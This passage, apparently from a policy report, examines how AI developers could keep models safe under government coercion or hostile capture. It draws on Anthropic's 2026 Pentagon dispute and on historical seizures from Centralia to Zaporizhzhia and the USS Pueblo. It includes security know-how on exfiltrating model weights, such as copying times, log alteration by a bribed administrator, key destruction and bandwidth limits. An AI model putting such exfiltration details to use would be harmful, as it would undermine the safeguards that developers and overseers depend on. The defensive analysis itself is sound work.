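| Exclusion from Pentagon supply chains under the 2018 law | In force; Anthropic has asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case |

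Judge Karen Henderson dissented in the D.C. Circuit, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only deceptive and subversive acts because it appears in the statute beside words like "sabotage." She also pointed out that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk the same label.

In its October 13 petition for rehearing, Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) calls the decision troubling for contractors in general, though the technology trade group had already backed Anthropic in court. The legal scholar Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary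 when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to hear the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

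If the ruling stands, it will make resistance commitments harder to draft. A developer that openly promises to train its models to refuse certain orders would be describing conduct that the majority counted as a risk, and good intentions would not be a defense. The ruling is less of a threat to handover commitments. A developer could even reduce the uncertainty that troubled the majority by promising to give the Pentagon a record of every change in trained behavior with each new version, and to keep the old version available until officials had tested its replacement.

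The timing also shows why it is risky for developers to rely on the courts. Lin's first order came 27 days after Trump's post, when many agencies had already cut off Claude. In the other case, the D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. According to Clearinghouse, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military supply "during an active military conflict." The United States was fighting in Iran at the time. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, calling the order "a resounding victory for military readiness." The panel that issued the order included Henderson, who later voted for Anthropic. A developer that challenges a wartime order should expect judges to be at least as reluctant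 to suspend it.

### The June order

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the US government ordering it to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The letter cited national security but gave no specific details of the concern, according to a company statement reproduced in Willison's *13th June 2026* (2026). A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

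Anthropic switched off both models for every customer that day to be sure of complying with the letter. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the letter did not demand a general shutdown, but Anthropic presumably had no quick way to tell which users were foreign. Its other models stayed available, and access to these two returned around July 1.

American export rules have long treated showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so such an order can apply to a company's own employees. Any foreign researcher at Anthropic who was testing Fable 5 for dangerous behavior, or investigating its misuse, would have lost access along with the customers. It is unclear how many safety staff this affected or who took over their work.

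The shutdown probably limited the harm, because with no customers using the models, there was less misuse to catch. An order would be more dangerous if it removed foreign safety staff while the models kept running, for example because the military needed the models. Anthropic could prepare for that by making sure that, for each essential safety task, someone who could lawfully stay on the job knew how to do it.

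Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's client alert, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Such controls would have let Anthropic keep serving Americans in June. They would also make a similar order much less disruptive, but officials may be quicker to issue an order that doesn't affect American customers. The handover example involves the same trade-off on a larger scale.

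### What people had prepared and what they improvised

Anthropic's two limits were its most important preparation. They were in writing, the Pentagon had known about them for years, and the company had thought through its reasons for them. Anthropic also offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. But it apparently had no agreed procedure for dealing with a customer that wanted to keep Claude and drop the limits.

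The government had also prepared, but it ignored much of its preparation. Hegseth's January directive gave contract officials a clear rule, and both supply chain statutes set out steps to take before excluding a company, including considering less drastic measures. The President and Hegseth announced the outcome on social media first, and officials assembled the justification over the next few days. The written procedures did not slow them down, but the failure to follow them later gave Lin several grounds for ruling against the government.

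In June there was even less guidance to follow, which caused the confusion over who had the authority to restrict access. Anthropic revised its main safety policy about a week after access returned, but did not add the missing guidance.

The table compares both cases with the five conditions for a commitment that holds.

| Condition | The Pentagon's demand | The June order |
|---|---|---|
| Clear trigger | The demand was explicit, but the two limits left room for argument | A dated letter with a clear instruction and no detailed reason |
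| Outside enforcer | Courts could review the punishment but not impose the limits | No outside body reviewed the order before the shutdown |
| Escape clause with terms of return | Disputed talk of case-by-case exceptions | None in Anthropic's policy |
| Bearable cost | Billions of dollars in revenue at risk until Lin's injunction | Two leading models offline for almost three weeks |
| Prior knowledge | The Pentagon had worked under the limits since 2024 | No settled procedure that both sides knew |

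The first and third conditions were the most damaging in the Pentagon dispute. Neither "mass surveillance" nor "lethal autonomous warfare" has an obvious boundary, and the D.C. Circuit relied on the confusion over whether the limits applied to a particular military operation. Agreeing in peacetime on a list of permitted and prohibited examples might have reduced that uncertainty.

The problem with exceptions was who would grant them. Michael said that at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a limit. He called this an "approval role" in military operations. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought anything beyond its usage policies. But if Michael's account is roughly accurate, Anthropic may have meant the offer as a concession, while the Pentagon saw it as a veto. An exception that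 took effect when a named official signed a written finding, with a copy to the congressional intelligence committees, would have given the military flexibility without requiring it to call the company during a battle.

The financial cost to Anthropic is harder to judge. The company refused the government's demands even though it estimated that the full set of penalties could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, many times the value of its Pentagon agreement, and over a hundred business customers contacted it, worried about being associated with it. The government later cited Anthropic's rapid growth in the spring as proof that the blacklisting had done little harm. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was protecting the company by then. Anthropic has kept its promise so far, but mostly under easier conditions than those the government threatened. A smaller developer,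 or one that lost its first request for an injunction, might have given in.

Two cases involving one company and one administration can't show how often developers resist. Anthropic's refusal produced lawsuits and thousands of pages of records, while a developer that quietly accepts a demand leaves almost nothing for outsiders to study, so resistance looks more common than it is. Neither case was a seizure. The government didn't take Anthropic's weights, run its data centers or replace its managers, and it never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act. The cases are better evidence about the early stages of state control. They show that officials can act in hours, that their demands may contradict each other, and that a company may respond differently to a contract term it can refuse than to an order it can't.

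### Whether a supplier may limit an elected government

The government's main objection to Anthropic's limits was about legitimacy, since voters elect the president who commands the armed forces and did not elect Amodei. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes the argument more calmly for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but not that a supplier the military depends on may keep control over lawful uses of its product.

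The objection is strongest when the military can't easily switch suppliers. Trump and Hegseth both called Anthropic a danger, yet both allowed months to phase out its products, which suggests switching was difficult. A developer that could cut off a model during a war, or whose approval was required for individual missions, would hold a power that democracies normally reserve for officials.

Anthropic replied that it had never claimed such a power. Amodei wrote on February 26 that military decisions belong to the Pentagon, not to private companies. The company's lawyers argued that a seller may set terms that a buyer is free to refuse. At the May hearing covered by Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, the company's lawyer said the government could choose not to buy Claude. Lin also stressed that the Pentagon was free to pick another vendor, and her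 rulings did not require it to keep using Anthropic's products.

This is a good answer for one developer among several, but it becomes weaker if the others adopt the same limits. If every frontier developer signed a common crisis safety plan that ruled out autonomous weapons, the Pentagon would have no other frontier developer to buy from, and a handful of companies would in effect be deciding how the country could fight. Coordination would make a commitment to resist effective, but also harder to defend as an ordinary choice about what to sell.

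Another reply is that Congress should write the rules. "All lawful uses" protects people only as well as the law does, and Anthropic's complaint about surveillance was that the law had not kept up with AI. A statute could specify when the military may use AI to select targets, or how much data about Americans an agency may combine and search. It would apply to every supplier, so the Pentagon couldn't avoid it by switching to OpenAI, and voters could hold legislators accountable for it. Until Congress acts, though, someone else has to set the limits. The Pentagon's approach leaves this to executive officials, who interpret laws written before these models existed and often do so in secret, while Anthropic's leaves it to a company that the public can't vote out.

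A developer could answer much of the objection by making its limits temporary. Its contract might prohibit a use only until Congress passed a law on that specific use, which would then replace the company's limit. If Congress authorized a use the developer still considered unsafe, the developer could decline to renew the contract and help the military move to another supplier, as Amodei offered to do.

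## When the state took over firms: what happened to safety

In 2026 the US government pressured Anthropic and gave it orders but never ran it, so evidence about what happens to safety once officials are in charge has to come from other industries. The government took over the railways during the First World War, hired the chemical company DuPont to build and run a plutonium plant during the Second World War, and took over the coal mines just after that war.

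jhallard warned about losing key staff and their unwritten, or *tacit*, knowledge. The three older cases can test only part of that warning, because in each one the government kept experienced people at work. They do show whether keeping those people was enough.

### A safety code for the coal mines

In the spring of 1946, soft-coal miners across the country stopped work because their union and the mine owners could not agree on a new contract. On May 21, President Truman ordered the seizure of the mines under the War Labor Disputes Act, whereas his 1952 seizure of the steel mills had no statute behind it. Eight days later, Secretary of the Interior Julius Krug and John L. Lewis, president of the United Mine Workers, signed a contract for the period of government control. *The Miners' Case and the Public Interest* (Wieck 1947) reprints the contract and parts of the safety code that followed,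 neither of which had been agreed on before the takeover.

The takeover strengthened the mines' safety rules. Since 1941, the federal Bureau of Mines had been able to enter a mine without the owner's consent, but it could not make the owner fix anything. Under the contract, the Bureau wrote a safety code, which took effect on July 29. The Coal Mines Administration, which held the mines for the government, could now discipline or replace a manager who left violations uncorrected. Each local union could also choose a safety committee. If the committee believed that miners were in immediate danger, the manager had to take them out of the area, unless the Administration decided that the committee was misusing its authority.

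The owners protested the code and the committees the day after Krug signed. They lost little else, because they kept their property and their managers kept running the mines. Mary van Kleeck, who introduced Wieck's chronology, wrote that the federal administrator became "a kind of chief personnel manager" for an industry whose owners still made the policy.

Enforcing the code took several steps. An inspector who found a violation reported it to the mine's manager. If the manager didn't correct it promptly, the inspector told the director of the Bureau, who investigated as he saw fit and passed the matter to the Coal Mines Administration. The manager could contest the charge in writing, and the Administration could hold hearings before it acted. In cases of "imminent and serious danger," the inspector telephoned the director and the Administration had to remove the miners at once.

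The code also had escape clauses. A mine did not have to use equipment it couldn't obtain, and the Administration could suspend any provision at any mine to avoid "irreparable damage or great injustice." The suspension was to last while officials reviewed the provision, but the code set no time limit for the review.

### Five years of warnings at Centralia

The Centralia No. 5 mine in southern Illinois was dry and full of fine coal dust, which can explode. The standard protection is rock dust, a powdered stone that miners spread over the coal dust to keep it from carrying a flame. *The Reporter and the Mine Disaster* (Boomhower, 2018) relies mainly on John Bartlow Martin, a journalist who went through the state's files after the explosion. He found that a state inspector, Driscoll Scanlan, had warned in report after report that the dust could explode. The director of the state's mines department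 never saw the first thirteen reports. His deputy read some of them and sent the company form letters agreeing with Scanlan. Federal inspectors began visiting in 1942, found the same violations and made the same recommendations.

The company did not remove the dust. According to Martin, it did not reply, but a book review in the Illinois Times says company officials answered that the changes would take too much time and money and that they had a patriotic duty to produce coal.

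About a year before the explosion, four officers of the local union wrote to Governor Dwight Green, begging him to "please save our lives" by making his department enforce the law. Green later said a committee had looked into the complaint and reported that it "sounds a good deal worse than it really is."

Federal inspectors returned in November 1946, when the mine was under government control and the code was in force. In testimony that Past Daily's *April 3, 1947* reproduces, Lewis told Congress that their report recorded too much coal dust, no rock dust, and at one point too little air for the measuring instrument to register. The company was also setting off explosives while miners were underground, in breach of state law. State and federal inspectors both reported on the mine again about a week before the explosion, according to newspaper reports collected in US Deadly Events' *1947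 — Mar 25, blasting causes dust explosion, Centralia No. 5 Coal Mine*.

On March 25, 1947, near the end of the shift, workers fired explosive charges to loosen coal while most of the others waited underground for the ride out. A charge ignited the dust, and 111 of the 142 people in the mine died, including three of the four who had written to the governor.

According to the United States Mine Rescue Association's *Centralia No. 5 Mine Explosion*, the Bureau's investigators found that the explosion had died out where it reached tunnels treated with rock dust. The code was therefore sound on the point that mattered most, but the company had spread no rock dust in the rooms where miners dug coal and had stopped at least 500 feet short of the working faces.

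### Why nobody corrected known violations

According to Lewis, who had accused him of criminal negligence, Krug's defense was that the inspectors had not reported an imminent danger. Lewis was a hostile source, but his account fits the code, which allowed a quick evacuation only for imminent danger. The danger in a dusty mine changes little from day to day, so an inspector may never find a day on which to call it imminent. Lewis told Congress that such a mine is in imminent danger all the time. A trigger that anyone could measure, such as the distance between the last rock dust and the working face, would have avoided the argument. An AI model whose monitoring has stopped poses the same difficulty, because it may run for months without causing harm. A crisis safety plan should treat the loss of monitoring as the trigger, without requiring proof that an accident is near.

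The officials who had to enforce the code also had to keep the mines producing. In a memorandum accompanying the code, the Coal Mines Administration invited revisions that would avoid interfering with "the maximum production of coal consistent with safety." Krug ran the mines and, as Secretary of the Interior, also oversaw the Bureau of Mines, whose inspectors were finding the violations. No federal official outside his department was responsible for telling him to close a mine.

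There were too few people to enforce the safety code and too many violations to close every mine that broke it. N. H. Collisson, the naval captain who ran the Coal Mines Administration, blamed a lack of personnel in an interview the day after the explosion, according to Papers Past's *Inquiry Urged into Mine Disaster*. Wieck reports figures that Lewis based on a letter from the Bureau's director. Inspectors had found 46,521 violations in 1,723 inspections under the code, an average of 27 per inspection, and only two mines had complied completely. Closing all the others would have cut off the country's coal, so managers had little reason to fear closure. Krug could have replaced individual managers without stopping production, but the Centralia Coal Company's own officers were still running No. 5 when it exploded.

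The pace of production made repairs harder. A spokesman for Illinois mine owners said the six-day week left no time to maintain safety standards. He had an obvious interest in blaming the schedule, but his explanation is plausible. An AI developer filling priority orders in a war could also struggle to find time for safety testing.

The union had some power too. Newspaper columnists pointed out that Lewis had copies of the inspection reports and had not acted on them. He answered that the miners had walked out for 17 days in November and December, and that a court had made them go back. That answer is weaker than it sounds, because when the union voted in October to reopen the contract, it listed pay, hours, vacations and the welfare fund among the changes it wanted but did not mention safety by name.

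The local safety committees could have ordered miners out without calling a strike. Wieck describes them as naturally reluctant to decide the difficult technical question of whether a mine might explode. At Centralia, two of the people who signed the letter to the governor belonged to the union's mine committee, so they already feared the mine. Giving employees the right to stop work, as Hastings-Woodhouse proposes for an AI project, may achieve little if they have to prove that the danger is immediate.

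### What changed after the explosion

On April 3, nine days after the explosion, Krug closed 518 mines that employed 102,000 people. He chose them by checking existing inspection reports for poor ventilation, missing rock dust, unsafe blasting and open flames in gassy mines. The code, managers and inspectors were the same as before the explosion, but now 111 people were dead and both houses of Congress were investigating whether federal officials had been negligent.

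Brinley (1967), in *Government and Labor*, interprets the closures as an attempt to save face. Whatever his motives, Krug had the information and the authority to close about a fifth of the 2,531 mines under his control, and used them only when he was in trouble himself. The other mines could reopen once their managers had reviewed conditions, consulted the safety committees and certified in writing that there was no imminent danger. This left much of the judgment to the managers whose many violations appeared in the reports.

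Government control may still have made the mines somewhat safer overall. An official told the Wilmington Morning Star (1947) that the safety record had shown "steady improvement" since the takeover and that deaths had fallen. But the official worked for the agency that Lewis was accusing, and one year's deaths are a poor measure of safety when a single explosion can kill over a hundred people. The takeover didn't create the danger at Centralia, which inspectors had been describing since 1942, but the government did not enforce the rule it wrote against that danger after taking over the mine.

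Federal inspectors lost their enforcement powers when the takeover ended. *Administration of the Federal Coal-Mine Safety Act, 1952-61* says they had temporary authority to close imminently dangerous mines, which is more than the code's text gave them, but that authority expired on June 30, 1947. Congress urged the Bureau to keep inspecting and to report violations to the states, according to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2015). The first federal regulations for these mines, issued under a 1947 law, had no enforcement provisions, and the law expired after twelve months.

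In December 1951 an explosion at West Frankfort, Illinois, killed 119 miners. Truman (1952) reminded Congress of Centralia when he asked it to act, and in July 1952 he signed an amended safety law. A plan for an AI developer should therefore also cover what happens when the government gives the company back, because safety staff whose authority comes only from an emergency order will lose it when the emergency ends.

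### The railways under federal control

The government ran the railways from December 1917 to March 1920. Congress guaranteed the owners an income based on their earlier profits, and the new Railroad Administration relied mostly on the companies' own officers and crews. The main difference from coal was that the safety regulator was separate from the operator. The Interstate Commerce Commission had enforced railway safety laws since the 1890s, and it kept investigating accidents while the Railroad Administration ran the trains.

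On July 9, 1918, two passenger trains collided head-on on a single track in Nashville, killing about a hundred people. The Commission found that one crew had gone ahead without making sure that the other train had passed. Crews had made such mistakes before federal control too, so the collision is little evidence of how that control affected safety. An independent investigator could explain the accident publicly, but only after it was too late to protect the passengers.

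National accident figures also don't show how government control affected safety. Fewer people died on the railways in 1919 than in 1917, but the war had crowded the lines with traffic and taken experienced workers into the army, and both pressures eased after the armistice. Comparing the years would require separating the effect of government control from that of the war that led to it. The same problem would arise if the government took over an AI developer during a war.

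### DuPont at Hanford

The plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, is the closest case to terms set in advance. In late 1942 the government asked DuPont to design, build and run the plant, but did not seize the company. DuPont was reluctant and negotiated terms before agreeing. It would be paid its costs and a fee of one dollar, take no patents, and leave after the war, and the government would cover its liability for accidents. DuPont also kept control of the engineering and assigned it to people who had spent their careers building chemical plants.

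The caution of DuPont's engineers kept the first large reactor running. The B Reactor was a block of graphite with horizontal channels for uranium fuel. Physicists in Chicago had calculated that it needed about 1,500 channels. DuPont's engineers wanted a margin for error and built 2,004, though some of the physicists thought this a waste of time. When the reactor started up in September 1944, its power rose and then fell to zero within hours. Xenon, a gas that forms as uranium splits, was absorbing the neutrons the reactor needed. Loading fuel into the spare channels supplied enough extra neutrons to overcome the loss.

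This was a success for experienced staff with the authority to overrule their client's scientists. It was less clearly a success for safety, because the xenon threatened plutonium production more than it threatened lives. Wartime governments are also most willing to fund margins that protect output.

The people who lived around Hanford had less protection. To get plutonium quickly, the plant processed its fuel before much of the radioactivity had decayed, and released large amounts of radioactive iodine into the air. Some settled on pastures and got into milk. Reactor cooling water carried other radioactive material into the Columbia River, and waste tanks from those years later leaked. The neighbors could not object because the project was secret, and the government did not release the main records until 1986. DuPont's habits did not prevent these harms, and no outside body had the power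 to prevent them.

### Would a seized AI developer lose what makes it safe?

jhallard's argument is mainly about losing capability. The decline begins before anyone resigns. Employees stop working late, communicate more formally and write documents to protect themselves, so the retrained model that the government demanded takes twice as long as usual. The resignations add to the delay, because replacements have to learn fragile systems. In the end the government controls a company that has fallen behind its rivals. jhallard points to Meta, which hired leading researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind at enormous salaries and still did not catch up, as a sign that a team's knowledge doesn't come with the individuals.

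None of the three older cases refutes this, because none involved a mass departure. People stayed partly because of the terms. Mine owners kept their managers and their profits, railway owners had a guaranteed income, and DuPont had written its own conditions. A government could offer similar terms to keep an AI developer's staff, but it would have to leave much of the company's management alone, including people who might resist its orders.

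Many miners also had nowhere else to go. A young miner told Martin that he earned $13.05 a day, when the railways paid eight or nine dollars and there was no other work nearby. He hated going underground but went anyway. Leading AI researchers, by contrast, can change employers easily. The government could also use court orders to keep miners at work, which would work less well on researchers. The Supreme Court ruled in March 1947 that miners in seized mines were federal employees, and upheld fines against Lewis and the union for ignoring a court order during the walkout. Such an order can end a strike, but as jhallard notes, nobody can compel a researcher to do their best work.

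Centralia is a serious problem for the further idea that keeping the staff would keep the safeguards. The miners, managers and inspectors all stayed, and their knowledge of the danger was extensively documented in the files of two governments. jhallard may well be right that losing alignment researchers would make a model less safe, but a developer could keep all of them and still have an accident if nobody had to act on their reports.

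### Code, enforcer or staff

The coal case gives the best evidence on which of these mattered most, because we can compare the same mines over a few weeks. The code and the staff were the same in March and April 1947, but enforcement went from almost nothing to 518 closures. This suggests that the enforcer mattered most, though it doesn't prove that the closures saved lives. Krug also needed the code and the inspectors' reports to know which mines to close.

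Hanford suggests that staff matter most when a technology is new and nobody yet knows what the rules should require. No one could have written a regulation about xenon in 1943. In this, frontier AI is more like Hanford than coal mining, where the remedy was known and cheap. But DuPont's engineers could protect the reactor only because they had the authority to insist on a bigger one. An alignment researcher who stays on after a takeover without that authority is more like Scanlan, who kept reporting hazards without getting them fixed.

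Like the two Anthropic disputes, these cases can't show what usually happens, because people remember Centralia and Nashville for the deaths and the B Reactor for an unusual precaution that worked. All three takeovers were also carried out by an elected government that wanted coal mining, train service and plutonium production to continue. They are therefore a poor guide to hostile capture, such as an army occupying a nuclear plant.

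The inspectors worked for Krug, who was also responsible for producing coal. A government that takes over one of its own AI developers could create the same conflict of interest. If the Pentagon took over a developer, for example, the people with the power to suspend a model should not report to the officials waiting to use it.

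## When reactors, laboratories and secrets fell into hostile hands

An independent safety official can restrain a government that obeys its own laws, but an invading army may ignore both. Since the 1960s, foreign forces and armed factions have seized nuclear plants, a disease laboratory and equipment containing military secrets. These cases are the closest available evidence about the hostile capture of an AI developer, because the people in charge suddenly lost control to captors who had made them no promises.

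### Chernobyl's four-week shift

Russian troops occupied the Chernobyl nuclear site in Ukraine on February 24, 2022, the first day of their invasion. Its last working reactor had closed in 2000, but the site still held more than 20,000 used fuel assemblies, most of them under water. The workers on duty expected to go home after about twelve hours. Instead, more than 200 technicians and guards stayed under Russian control for almost four weeks, until a relief shift arrived on March 20.

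On March 9 the site lost its outside electricity and ran on diesel generators for several days. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, saw no critical effect on safety because the fuel had cooled for over twenty years and the water in the storage pool could absorb the remaining heat. The exhausted workers would have had much less time if the fuel had come from a reactor that was running the week before.

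The expert staff at Chernobyl stayed at their posts, which is the main aim of a handover commitment, but they stayed because armed men wouldn't let them leave. Under a crisis safety plan that covers only staff retention, this would count as a success, so a plan should also cover rest, relief shifts and the right to go home. Captors won't feel bound by those terms, but outside negotiators will at least be able to ask for something specific, as the IAEA did when it pressed for a change of shift.

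### Seven pillars, and an occupied plant

The IAEA drew up its list of what a nuclear site needs in wartime only after Russia had invaded Ukraine. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, presented the seven "indispensable pillars" on March 2, 2022. Two days later, Russian troops seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, the largest in Europe.

| Pillar | An example of its failure in Ukraine |
|---|---|
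| Physical integrity | A drone tore a hole in Chernobyl's protective shelter in February 2025 |
| Working safety and security systems | Troops parked military vehicles in Zaporizhzhia's turbine halls |
| Staff free to do their jobs without undue pressure | Troops kept Chernobyl's shift at work for almost four weeks |
| Outside electricity | Zaporizhzhia has lost it 28 times |
| Supply chains | Zaporizhzhia reportedly went from March until about December 1, 2026 without a diesel delivery |
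| Radiation monitoring and emergency arrangements | Automatic radiation readings from the Chernobyl area stopped |
| Communication with the regulator | Chernobyl lost direct contact with Ukraine's regulator |

According to the IAEA's *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2023), the first year of war compromised all seven pillars. In 2024 the IAEA still considered all of them wholly or partly compromised at Zaporizhzhia. Energoatom's *IAEA Head* (2025) reports that Grossi put the number at six by September 2025. Violating the pillars carries no penalty and neither army had agreed to them beforehand, so they lack two of the five conditions for a commitment that holds. They have been more useful as a checklist than as a commitment, because an inspector can report which ones have failed.

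IAEA staff have been stationed at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant since September 1, 2022. They can't give orders, and their access depends on Russia's permission. But Russia and Ukraine routinely blame each other for endangering the plant, and the monitors give the rest of the world an account from people who work for neither.

Their presence has also helped the IAEA negotiate repairs. On November 25, 2026, the plant lost its last outside power line, reportedly because of military activity. World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026) reports that the plant had to rely on its emergency generators for the 28th time since the invasion. The plant told the IAEA that it had enough diesel for more than ten days. On December 5, Russia and Ukraine began a ninth local ceasefire arranged by the IAEA, and crews completed crucial repairs. Xinhua's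 *9th local ceasefire takes effect at Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, repairs completed* (2026) adds that the IAEA sent a team to observe the work.

The occupation has not caused a major release of radiation, but it is hard to know how much credit the monitors deserve, because the reactors are shut down and both armies would suffer from an accident. Outside evaluators at a captured AI developer could report and negotiate in a similar way, but their job would be harder. Anyone at Zaporizhzhia can tell whether a power line is working, but an evaluator might be unable to tell whether someone had copied a model's weights.

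Two organizations also claimed to employ the plant's staff. Russia assigned the plant to a new state company in October 2022, while Ukraine's Energoatom still considered the plant its own. By May 2023 a "significantly reduced" Ukrainian staff was running it, according to Global Issues' *IAEA chief outlines five principles to avert nuclear ‘catastrophe’ in Ukraine* (2023). In February 2024 the occupiers barred the remaining workers who had refused Russian contracts. Those workers had to choose between accepting the occupier's authority and leaving the reactors to fewer people. A developer's plan should tell its staff whether they may keep doing safety work for an unlawful captor, so that they don't have to choose between loyalty and safety on their own.

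### Two ways to lose a laboratory

In March 2022 the World Health Organization (WHO) told Reuters that it had advised Ukraine to destroy "high-threat pathogens" in its public health laboratories to prevent spills, according to Malay Mail's *WHO says it advised Ukraine to destroy pathogens in health labs* (2022). The WHO did not say which pathogens it meant or whether Ukraine had followed the advice.

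Russian officials were already claiming that Ukraine had hurriedly destroyed samples to conceal a weapons program. Annie Lab (2022), a fact-checking project, found that the WHO's advice was part of its ordinary work on laboratory safety. Still, the accusation shows that an enemy can present last-minute destruction as proof of guilt. A developer could reduce that risk by deleting dangerous models on a published schedule, with an outside witness.

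Fighters in Sudan's civil war seized the national public health laboratory in Khartoum in April 2023. They "kicked out all the technicians" and used the building as a military base, the WHO's representative said in Medical Xpress' *'Huge biological risk' after Sudan fighters occupy lab* (2023). He did not say which side they were on. The laboratory held measles, cholera, drug-resistant tuberculosis and a form of poliovirus, according to WHO (2023). Radio Univers' *Sudan crisis* reports that power cuts were making it impossible to manage the material properly. These warnings date from the first days of the occupation and don't establish that anyone became infected.

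The Russian troops at Chernobyl needed the staff, but the fighters in Khartoum apparently needed only a building. A plan that relies on captors to value expertise fails when they don't know or care what they have captured. AI has one advantage here, because a model does nothing when its servers are off. A developer could set its servers to stop unless authorized staff renewed their permission every few hours. This would protect against captors who threw the staff out, but not against captors who forced them to renew the permission.

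### Twenty to forty minutes on the USS *Pueblo*

North Korea captured the American intelligence ship USS *Pueblo* on January 23, 1968. The National Security Agency (NSA) later questioned the crew about what they had managed to destroy. Its declassified *Cryptologic/Cryptographic Damage Assessment* contains the findings.

The crew had 20 to 40 minutes to destroy classified material. An order to prepare for emergency destruction came fairly early, but they mostly waited until the North Koreans opened fire. They burned papers in two or three trash cans in a passageway and stuffed others into weighted bags to throw overboard. When those ran out, they used laundry bags and mattress covers, but only one bag went over the side. The NSA estimated that North Korea obtained 50 to 80 percent of the classified documents. The range is wide because nobody knew how many torn pages the North Koreans had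 pieced together.

The crew did even worse with the equipment, destroying only about 5 percent of it beyond repair. Working in a cramped room with a few fire axes and sledgehammers, they smashed the front panels, which jammed the machines in their racks and kept the crew from reaching the parts inside. The NSA blamed a lack of training, an inadequate or unfamiliar destruction plan, and primitive tools. A Navy court of inquiry recommended trying the captain and the officer in charge of the intelligence detachment, partly for failing to train the crew in emergency destruction, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. The Secretary of the Navy dropped the charges.

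Much of the material should not have been on the ship. The crew still had the encryption keys for November and December 1967, although Navy rules required them to destroy each month's keys by the middle of the next month. The Navy had mailed the ship a list authorizing the destruction, but the post office returned it undelivered. Officials ashore assumed that the crew had destroyed the keys anyway, so nobody checked which old messages were now at risk. The *Pueblo* also carried four encryption machines that it had no keys to operate. The NSA considered the excess equipment and materials the most significant cryptographic loss.

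In February 1969 the NSA's deputy director reported that the agency had since begun reviewing what ships and other mobile units carried, so that there would be less to lose. A developer could likewise limit what it could lose by routinely deleting old models, test versions and forgotten backups.

### The same mistake at Hainan

On April 1, 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft, which made an emergency landing on China's Hainan Island. The 24 people aboard had about 40 minutes between the collision and the landing, according to a news report archived by News Sniffer.

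Investigators from the Navy and the NSA interviewed the crew and re-enacted the crew's attempts to destroy classified material. Their 117-page report leaked years later. According to The Intercept's *Snowden Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China* (2017), the crew had no proper tools and had never done an emergency destruction drill, even though Chinese jets had previously come close to American aircraft in the area. According to CBS News, a separate Navy report, which the government released in censored form, found no fault with the crew but recommended regular drills. The capture of the *Pueblo* and its crew had shown the need for such drills 33 years earlier.

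Although China got sensitive equipment and large volumes of technical data from the EP-3, the crew had one important success. They threw most of the encryption keys out of the aircraft, according to the leaked *10th Anniversary Edition EP-3 Damage Assessment*. Keys are light, and getting rid of them protects far more information than getting rid of the same weight of paper. In an emergency, people are much more likely to finish a small job they identified beforehand than to demolish a room full of machines.

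### Why late destruction may not protect a model

A developer could use the same method by encrypting its stored weights and destroying the keys in an emergency. Destroying the keys takes seconds, while overwriting or smashing every drive might take hours. The method doesn't protect a running model, because the servers must keep a usable copy in memory. It also fails if someone has already taken a usable copy.

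The *Pueblo* case shows how badly an undetected copy can mislead people. The NSA concluded that the captured encryption machines posed little threat because the Soviet Union, which would probably receive them, lacked current keys. It did not know that an American spy ring run by John Walker, a Navy officer, was supplying the Soviets with those keys, as the National Security Archive explains. The Americans knew they had lost the machines, since the ship was in a North Korean port, but they learned about the keys only in the 1980s.

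Model weights are more like the keys than the machines, because a thief can copy them. A one-terabyte model could be copied over a connection of 10 gigabits per second in about 13 minutes, less time than the *Pueblo*'s crew had to burn their papers. A careful thief might leave no trace in the logs, and one who had bribed an administrator might alter them. If the developer then destroyed its own copy as invaders arrived, it would lose the model without keeping it out of hostile hands.

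Slowing the copying is therefore more useful than speeding up the destruction. If the developer limited all outgoing traffic from the servers that hold the weights to 10 megabits per second, copying the same model would take over nine days, which would give someone a chance to notice. Soldiers could still carry off the drives, so the developer would need encryption as well.

People can also give away what they know. North Korea held the *Pueblo*'s crew for eleven months, and the NSA estimated that interrogating the technicians saved North Korean experts three to six months of analysis. This is another reason to ensure that no single employee can release the weights.

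### The Dutch instructions of 1937

A government can also prepare for capture by telling its people what to do. When war broke out in 1914, the mayor of the Dutch port of Harlingen told the head of his province that he would refuse to help a German invader, even if it meant his death. His alarmed superior replied that refusing could endanger both the mayor and the townspeople (Romijn (2003), in *'Boosaardig bestuur'*). The exchange led to a wartime guideline, on which the cabinet based new instructions in 1937.

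Under the first of the 31 articles, officials were to stay at their posts in the interest of the population, but leave if staying would help the enemy much more than their own people. Other articles adapted the international rules on occupation. One prohibited deporting people on any considerable scale to punish, to coerce, or to make them work elsewhere.

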